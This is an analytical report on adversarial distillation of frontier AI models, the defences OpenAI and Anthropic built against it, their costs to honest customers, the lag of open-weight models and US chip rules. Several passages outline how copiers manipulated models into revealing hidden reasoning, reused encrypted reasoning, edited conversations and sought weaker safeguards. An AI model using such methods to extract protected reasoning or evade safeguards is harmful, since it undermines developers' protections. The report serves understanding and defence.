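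Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly reached it through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. The operators open these accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Some companies could get Claude's answers without querying it themselves. SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from data vendors, which had come from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it.

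OpenAI described a separate campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It explains that the operators manipulated the models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, partly by reusing encrypted reasoning outside the conversation it came from. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

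Those figures are tiny next to Anthropic's, but OpenAI counted only prompts that tried to extract reasoning, whether or not they succeeded. Ordinary usage caps are a poor defence because, on the two busiest days, the average user in OpenAI's count sent about four such prompts, far fewer than an enthusiastic student might send in an evening. Alibaba's operation was easier to spot. At its peak, just over 3,500 accounts held nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each.

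These accusations all come from companies that compete with the accused and want the US government to act against them. Anthropic supports its claims with a good deal of detail. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the campaign it reported to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding more information for security reasons. Both companies have named Moonshot, which adds some weight, though they also share information about distillation with each other. Large-scale copying seems very likely to have taken place. Outsiders have much less evidence about who ordered a particular campaign or how much each company gained from it.

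### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, includes a test of whether hiding a model's reasoning traces helps prevent copying. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that ordinary users can see and the other on the full traces. Both students then got a small amount of reinforcement learning.

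OpenAI tested the students on two sets of cybersecurity problems. One set, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in browsers and similar software. The table shows their scores in per cent. Except in the third row, the students could use about 520,000 tokens for reasoning, the highest limit OpenAI tried.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
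| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after, with about 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces did better than the other on both tests when given a large token budget, but worse on ExploitBench when given a small one. It had probably learned to reason at length, as its teacher does, and ran out of tokens before it finished. Stealing the traces might therefore do little for a distiller who wants a cheap, quick model, but it would greatly help one who wants a capable hacking agent.

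OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits how much skill a copier can obtain. That is fair, although the student trained on summaries still reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Most of its score came from reinforcement learning, particularly on SEC-bench Pro, where that training raised it from 1.5 to 30.6. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures. To learn how much the summaries themselves contribute, someone would also have to test a student that had never seen OpenAI's outputs.

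Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who work outside the company, are less optimistic about partial protection. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains the student further. If they are right, developers may have to hide more or put more effort into finding copiers.

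### How well the new defences work

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend their models against individual copying requests and against larger campaigns. To block individual requests, OpenAI trains its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs. The API now ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. To stop campaigns, OpenAI looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and closes them together. It closes several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

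OpenAI tested its request-level defences by using six AI models as attackers. The attackers had only the information available to an outside user, and they adapted their tactics to the responses they received. They extracted the reasoning behind an earlier answer in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Their success rate at extracting the reasoning behind the current answer fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and because both the model and the defences changed, it is unclear how much each contributed.

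A low average success rate for attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a distiller who finds one method that works will drop the others and repeat it. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then based a larger campaign on the few that had succeeded. Even a success rate of 0.2% would have given that company about two dozen working methods. The developer's best protection is then to notice the repetition and close the accounts before the distiller has collected much.

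Anthropic said on 12 October that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts by then, some within two hours of an attack.

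A cut of that size would be a large improvement, but the campaigns had grown so big that the remainder could still be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic found that a student model can improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Whether the defences stop copying or only slow it may therefore depend on which end of Anthropic's range is closer to the truth.

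Copiers can also move to another developer's model. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable. When the safeguards spoiled the results, it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees choose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Even if one developer protects its own model, a copier can get similar skills from a less careful developer's model.

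### The cost to honest customers

People who chat with Claude or ChatGPT in an app will hardly notice most of these measures, but programmers who use the API will notice several.

The oldest drawback of measures against copying is that customers can't see the reasoning they pay for. In the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the programmer O’Shei (2026) argues that a reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. Without it, the agent may run longer before anybody notices, and might delete something important. Researchers also lose material. Some prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's traces, which Google quickly began to hide, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Giving customers a summary of the trace partly meets O’Shei's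 objection, but more informative summaries are also more useful to copiers.

Some customers have had to rebuild their software. Many programs edit long conversations, for example by replacing old messages with a summary to save tokens. Copiers use similar edits to expose hidden reasoning, so OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict them. OpenAI discards the reasoning that follows an edited message, so the model has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. Under Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* rules, the API returns an error unless the customer has agreed to drop the affected reasoning, and dropping it can use many more tokens. Both companies offer tools for shortening conversations safely, so customers mainly face some engineering work, which is easier for a large firm than for a programmer working alone.

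Anthropic at first applied preserved thinking only to API accounts opened since 31 August, because it saw the most abuse among them. So a start-up founded in September had to follow stricter rules than an established competitor using the same model, Fable 5.1. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic ended this unfairness by extending the rule to every API account, including those on the cloud platforms.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests by mistake, though Anthropic says its classifiers do this to fewer than 0.1% of them. If a software company sent Claude 10 million legitimate requests a month, a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 10,000 were blocked. The company would also pay for those, because since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if that safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. At five cents a request, the blocked ones would cost about $500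 a month, which a company of that size would hardly notice.

The interruptions could be more of a nuisance. If false alarms struck 0.1% of requests at random, an agent that needs 200 requests to finish a job would have about an 18% chance of hitting at least one. In practice they probably cluster. A program that sorts invoices might never trigger the filter, while one that asks Claude to explain its working to a student could do so often. The tutoring company's rate could then be well above the 0.1% average. OpenAI has published no false-alarm rate for its new defences, so its customers can't make even this rough calculation.

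Wrongful bans are rarer but do more damage. If OpenAI closed 20,000 accounts in a week and was right about 99% of them, 200 honest customers would lose their access. Anthropic can ask the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those who don't, which gives honest customers a way to stay. Customers may need that option if a proxy service has stolen their API key.

Resellers also face tighter rules. Since 20 November, anyone who runs a service that connects third parties directly to OpenAI's models has needed the company's prior approval, though a firm that only builds a model into a feature of its own app does not need it. The rule is clearly aimed at proxy services, which are the copiers' main route to the models and some of which sell their users' conversations. But many people in the United States and Europe legitimately use model-routing services to get models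 from several developers through one account. If OpenAI is slow to approve these services or rejects small ones, their customers will have to open accounts with OpenAI directly, and those who can't will lose access.

Rules about countries and ownership are the least precise way to tell copiers from other customers. Anthropic's rule against companies with majority owners in unsupported countries applies to a Singapore subsidiary with such owners even if it has never distilled anything. An honest subsidiary will obey the rule, but MiniMax's shell company shows how a determined copier can hide its owners. The rule may still make copying slower and more expensive, but it is much less accurate than a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

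Anthropic says it turned away meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. The sum is probably modest for a company of its size. Even at Fable 5.1's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between $10 million and $50 million, at most about 0.3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can afford to keep refusing this traffic, so it is unlikely to drop its defences when it next needs money.

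### Do better defences mean fewer blanket limits?

If a developer can stop customers from extracting a model's reasoning, it should, in principle, have less need to keep the model off the market or to exclude whole countries. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Zhipu's failure with Fable, a model on general sale, supports this view.

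So far, however, developers have added technical defences without dropping their rules about customers. OpenAI's new usage policy took effect on the day the company published its low extraction rates, and Anthropic has kept its ownership rule. A practical reason to keep such rules is that a classifier can judge a single request, but to break up a campaign the developer has to work out which accounts belong together and who is behind them. Copiers who can no longer steal the traces may also collect far more ordinary answers, which developers can't hide because customers pay for them. Better protection of the traces could therefore lead to more scrutiny of accounts.

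Developers will probably continue to check only accounts that look suspicious, because checking every customer would be expensive and would drive some of them to competitors. A bank in Milan with a company account and a steady pattern of use should pass easily. The burden will fall mostly on customers who superficially resemble copiers, such as new customers who send a lot of requests, people who buy through resellers, and firms with Chinese shareholders.

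Distillation could do more harm to access if the defences fail. A developer that could no longer protect a model on general sale might release the next one only to customers it knows well. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Restricted release would also suit a government that wanted a say over who the customers were.

### Sanctions and the rules for American firms

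Several American officials and companies want the government to punish copiers directly. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April, and by July Trump officials had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. American authorities later accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. 日本時事新聞 reports that in November OpenAI said it supported stronger export controls on chips and legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities from AI models.

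Congress may not need to act first. A proposal published by Just Security would have the government respond in stages with legal powers it already has. A new law could still help by defining distillation and specifying what evidence the government must have. A developer can ban an account on suspicion, but a sanction needs stronger evidence because it can cut a company off from much of the world's banking system. An unsupported statement like OpenAI's about Moonshot would be a weak basis for a sanction.

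Sanctions are better for ordinary customers than stricter account rules because they target the copier. They could still affect access indirectly. Sanctions against Moonshot might make it legally risky for American companies to host Kimi or build on it, even though its weights are public. A customer who had turned to Kimi because Claude was too expensive or too restricted could then lose Kimi as well. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado agrees that policymakers should take the threat seriously but wants a calibrated response that spares the wider AI industry.

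Like Anthropic, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the copying as a way around American chip controls, and so as a problem between countries. But the developers' terms apply to Americans too. OpenAI's policy forbids customers from using its models or their outputs to build a competing AI, whether for themselves or for someone else. This includes using them to write training data, grade answers or choose which data to keep.

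American start-ups have reason to complain about these rules. OpenAI's terms forbid them to train a rival model on GPT-6.2 Astra's answers. But they can download Kimi, which Anthropic accuses Moonshot of improving with Claude's answers, and build on that, as Cursor did with an earlier version. If the accusation is true, the rules make it easier for an American company to learn from American models through a Chinese model than directly.

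Developers can reasonably reply that no business has to help its rivals, wherever they are based. Licensing could serve both sides' interests. OpenAI or Anthropic could sell vetted American and allied companies the right to train on certain outputs, at a price that reflected the cost of developing the skills. This would give some of the companies that now build on Chinese models an alternative, and the developer would know which companies were training on its outputs. It would also create a new kind of selective access, because the developer would decide which of its potential competitors to license.

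### What would settle the question

Outside testers could do the most to clear this up. If OpenAI and Anthropic let an independent group attack their defences and count the false alarms, customers would know whether the rates of 0.2% and 0.1% are accurate outside the companies' own tests. The group should report false alarms separately for different kinds of work, since a low average can hide a high rate for tutors or security researchers. Figures on how many banned customers appealed and how many got their accounts back would show how often honest people lose access altogether.

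If Anthropic's next report shows a few thousand exchanges with copiers, down from millions, and other American developers see no matching rise, the defences will have worked. If the copiers have moved to whichever company is easiest to copy, pressure for common identity checks will grow.

The clearest sign that technical defences can replace blanket limits would be a developer relaxing those limits. Anthropic could, for example, let a Chinese-owned company in Singapore buy Claude after an identity check, on the grounds that its classifiers would catch any attempt to copy the model by distillation. If such copying stays rare through 2027 and Anthropic still refuses such customers, distillation will no longer explain much of its ownership rule. The main justification left would be the other reason Anthropic gave in 2025, the reach of Chinese law.

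## Are models behind the frontier a good enough substitute?

A Chinese-owned company in Singapore that can't buy Claude can still download Kimi, Moonshot's open-weight model. So can a bank in Milan that loses access to American models for a month, or no longer wants to risk losing it. How much either loses depends on how much worse the substitute is at the work they need done. Having a substitute also limits how much harm restrictions can do. If open-weight models trail the frontier by five months, making foreign customers wait eight months for a new American model would mostly send them to Moonshot.

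### Fixed standards and contests

For uses with a fixed standard, such as summarising a hospital's notes, a better model adds little once the current one is accurate enough. Open-weight models seem to have reached that point for a lot of programming this summer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the dividing line at tasks that would take a person about eight hours, below which either an open or a closed model does the job.

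Models behind the frontier are often cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of a long simulated attack that uses 100 million tokens. The attack cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

In a contest, whether a model is good enough depends on what the other side has. The clearest case is attack and defence, where a model some months old is already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker with that model doesn't need Mythos if the target is slow to update.

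Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A hospital that has only open-weight models is therefore roughly level with criminals who use them, but it lacks the head start that frontier access would give it.

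### Measuring the lag in months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. This test is generous, because the open-weight model had to win in only 5% of statistical resamplings of the data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

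*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag differently. It divides each of 17 benchmarks into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If o1-preview was the first closed model to pass a threshold and R1 was the first open one, the lag for that threshold is about 4.3 months. The post finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

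The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests or let some of the questions slip into their training data. The lag on private tests may be somewhat overstated, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. I would still give that longer lag more weight, because a customer's own work is more like a private test than a public one.

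Other estimates vary with the task. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short, specific hacking tasks, but only matched a model nearly seven months older on long attacks against a simulated network. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts six to seven months behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

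Kimi K3 prompted much lower estimates of the gap in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by government testers, found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall.

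The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 exactly 93 days earlier, on 1 September.

| What the estimate covers | Date (2026) | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index of benchmarks | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
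| Public benchmarks | Spring | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | Spring | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| CAISI's overall measure | April | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Hacking | July | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Length of task completed | September | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
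| Hacking | October | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Scores of earlier frontier models | December | 93 days | Raschka |

The lag behind the frontier shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's fell from a range of six to ten months in 2025. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. The average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, and proved the better guide.

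All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could test, so they leave out any models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves. If developers hold back more of their best models, the real lag could grow even as the published estimates of it shrink.

### How much difference a few months make

A lag of the same length leaves open models further behind in capability when progress is faster. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, and open models lag by 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When a closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, an open one can complete tasks of about seven hours at the same rate. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would make the ratio about 2.8.

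The Remote Labor Index gives a better idea of how much such a difference matters. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In the results Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 in November, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, while Anthropic's next tier down, Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. Stewart reported in October that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra came out only 67 days before Fable 5.2, a shorter gap than any lag in the table.

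Suppose a design agency has 100 projects that would cost $1,000 each if freelancers did them. It has a model attempt them all, pays $100 to have each attempt checked, and sends the failures to freelancers. Leaving aside the price of the model, the total cost falls from $100,000 to $68,700 with Fable 5.2 and to $89,000 with Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects but saves almost three times as much, because the agency pays $10,000 for checking with either model. If each check cost $300, using Fable 5.2 would still save $11,300, while using Opus 5.5 would cost $9,000 more than using no AI.

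Saving 11% would help an agency with no competitors. But a rival with Fable 5.2 could charge about $200 less per project, and the agency would lose customers even though its own model hadn't gotten worse. This supports Leicht's claim that firms need the best AI, at least for businesses that sell the kind of work in the index, which consists of whole projects near the limit of what models can do. Fable 5.2's advantage mostly disappears on routine work, where both models nearly always succeed.

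The index compares American models with each other, so it doesn't directly show how an open-weight model would do. If Kimi K3.1 Pro really matches the frontier of early September, I expect its score to be much closer to 21% than to 41%.

### The November chip rule

The lag may soon grow, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have trained on American chips outside China. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give firms headquartered in China, or their subsidiaries, more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*).

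The threshold is low for a company training a flagship model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them running at 40% of full speed would need more than seven months to train it. A company can't easily stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because the threshold applies to the total number of chips in data centres linked to work as one.

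The rule also affects chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies. So an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers now.

Commerce added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). American-owned buyers are exempt, so a Brazilian bank that wants chips to run an open-weight model on its own premises may have to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company in Brazil does not. The rule therefore makes it harder for customers in these five countries to stop depending on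 American companies.

### Can the Chinese developers keep up?

Early reports point to delays in Chinese models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blames better safeguards against distillation for that delay. The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Cornelißen estimates that Kimi K4 would in that case arrive around the middle of 2027. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up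 to nine months behind.

Longer gaps between releases would leave customers further behind the frontier, even if each new model were as close to it as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are three months behind at release. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model arrives, so customers are six months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, the average is nine. Another developer could reduce the lag by releasing a better model in between, but Z.ai, the obvious candidate, has the same problems.

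The reports of these delays rely on anonymous insiders, and a company that wants Washington to soften the rule has a reason to describe the damage as severe. Developers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons. But the account of GLM-5.5 comes from the rival side and matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims that their new defences work.

Some observers give the Chinese companies more credit. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for that model's success is that Z.ai is very good at its job, and notes that work on the GLM series began in 2021, well before ChatGPT. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the chip shortage is already leading Z.ai to find ways to use fewer chips.

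There is solid evidence that Chinese developers copy American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other Chinese documents, which show increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. The two sides disagree about how good the Chinese models would have been without the copying, and the documents can't settle that. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", which seems about right for the leading Chinese models in general.

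I expect the lag to grow in 2027, but not enough to make open-weight models useless as a substitute. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as 14. A nine-month lag would be well within that range, but it would matter much more in contests than it did in 2023, because nine months now covers several American releases.

### Will anyone keep publishing weights?

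Chinese developers could keep up and still stop giving their models away. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as hosted services. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It delayed publishing the weights until it had completed safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay was short, since Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking by mid-October. But Z.ai had still adopted much the same staged release as Anthropic and OpenAI, also for safety reasons.

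Beijing might also restrict the release of open models. In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both the American and Chinese governments as tightening control over frontier models. I have seen no sign of a Chinese ban on publishing weights, and open models win China influence abroad. But a government that came to see a model as a weapon would probably not let its maker give it to everyone. Companies may also become less willing to publish weights if losing cheap overseas chips and copied answers makes each model more expensive to develop.

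The alternatives from other countries are weaker, though they have improved. Epoch AI's data from May put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, at 141 points and Kimi K2.6 at 152. The open and closed frontiers were eight points apart, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google publishes the Gemma models, and the French company Mistral has published many of its own. Raschka's December estimate puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, a lag that goes back to the launch of Fable 5 in June.

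A company whose security rules exclude Chinese models would thus be about six months behind the frontier rather than three. Once it has downloaded Ergo, it is as safe from an American cut-off as it would be with Kimi. It can't count on getting Ergo's successor, but Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the bank in Milan could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro for years. But the model would fall further behind the frontier every month, and it would soon stop being an adequate substitute for competitive work.

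### Open weights still need chips

Running the largest open-weight models is expensive. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes of fast memory if they are compressed to half a byte each, as is common. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves some room for users' conversations. In late November a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to The Business Times. At that price, one server would cost about $500,000 a year, whether or not anyone used it.

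A large bank can afford that, and would probably want several. A small firm will rent access from a hosting company and pay by the token, so it will again depend on a hosted model. It is still better off than with Claude, because it can move to another host that runs the same weights. A general chip shortage would affect all the hosts, though. In June, Stewart summarised an Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

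The chip rule may ease this slightly for everyone except Chinese firms. Asian data centres have started approaching American clients to replace their Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October. One month of prices is weak evidence, but others could now run Kimi on chips that were previously used to train it.

Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. That lag is longer than for larger models, but a clinic could run such a model on a desktop computer, and nobody could cut off its access.

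### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to run the best open-weight models on the Remote Labor Index under the same conditions as Fable 5.2. A score near 40% would mean that a company could lose access to American models with little harm to most of its work. If the score were 10%, even a short interruption would be expensive for any business that relied on the best model.

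The first evidence on the outlook for Chinese developers should come in the spring. By then the 90-day deadline will have passed, and Commerce's licensing decisions will show whether it is cutting Chinese firms off or only requiring them to apply for licenses. If Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.5 by March and the model is four months behind on private tests, the gloomy reports were wrong. If neither GLM-5.5 nor Kimi K4 has appeared by the autumn, or if both appear only as hosted services, customers will have to rely more on companies like Amazon for new open-weight models.

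## What countries without their own frontier models can do

On 5 May, MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry, told parliament that it could not test Mythos. Officials relied instead on published evaluations and on partners who could use the model. The ministry knew of no local bank that had access. Nine days later, an opposition MP, Kenneth Tiong, complained that the country's new economic strategy assumed access to frontier AI. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026) reports that he wanted Singapore to trade its expertise in data centres for guaranteed access.

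After the June order, Tiong asked how far behind the frontier Singapore could accept being. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July without giving a figure. It said that frontier models help with specific work such as advanced research and cybersecurity, that such work is a small part of demand, and that Singapore would spread its use across several providers.

Europe took the June order worse. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies called the other six G7 members "quite annoyed and upset" (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission began assessing the effect on European users (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At the Évian summit, G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Commerce lifted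 the order two weeks later, which made an exemption less urgent, but the department can withdraw access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects statements from European researchers, who called the shutdown a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with Mythos or Fable, and would secure access through contracts tied to data centres and backed by trade threats. Governments can also use their hold over parts of the chip supply chain, or rely on open-weight models. Most will end up combining several of these options.

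### Trading data centres for access

Most foreign firms buy American AI through subscriptions or the API, on terms the developer can change. In "Import Imperatives", Leicht proposes that governments instead negotiate national agreements with the developers. These agreements would cover the state's own use and the terms on which private firms buy.

His remedies depend on what a country fears. If it fears rising prices, it should build its software so that one model can replace another. If it fears that suppliers will limit capacity, it should spread its contracts over data centres in several places, because countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil. If it fears a complete cut-off, it should have secure domestic data centres for national-security work, and perhaps join allies in keeping a weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, in business as a shared fallback. He warns against paying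 for protection from a cut-off when the real worry is price.

In "Cut Off", Leicht suggests that a country could offer an American company cheap electricity for a data centre in exchange for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If the company broke its promise, the country could cut the power and leave it with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. If Washington tried to restrict access, the company would have a reason to lobby against the restrictions.

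Suppose a country offers a 100-megawatt site. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site holds 50,000 chips. If each chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, the site can process about 4.3 trillion tokens a day, enough for 4.3 million people to use a million tokens each per day. That is more people than Norway's workforce. Germany, with about 46 million people in work, would need eleven such sites.

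The power assumption is slightly cautious. Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic taps SpaceX data centre in bid to meet AI demand* (2026) puts Anthropic's rented data centre in Memphis at over 220,000 chips and just over 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The speed of the chips matters far more. At 100 tokens a second, the same site would serve at most 430,000 heavy users, even with every chip busy day and night. If demand peaked at twice the average and users were unwilling to wait, both user totals would halve.

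Anthropic will soon have a site of about this size in Tydal, Norway. Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* puts it at 121 megawatts, with the first two halls due by the end of 2026 and the other two by the end of March. Hosting the site doesn't in itself give Norway a claim on what runs there and, according to the article, a European site doesn't guarantee that Claude's workloads or customers' data will stay in Europe.

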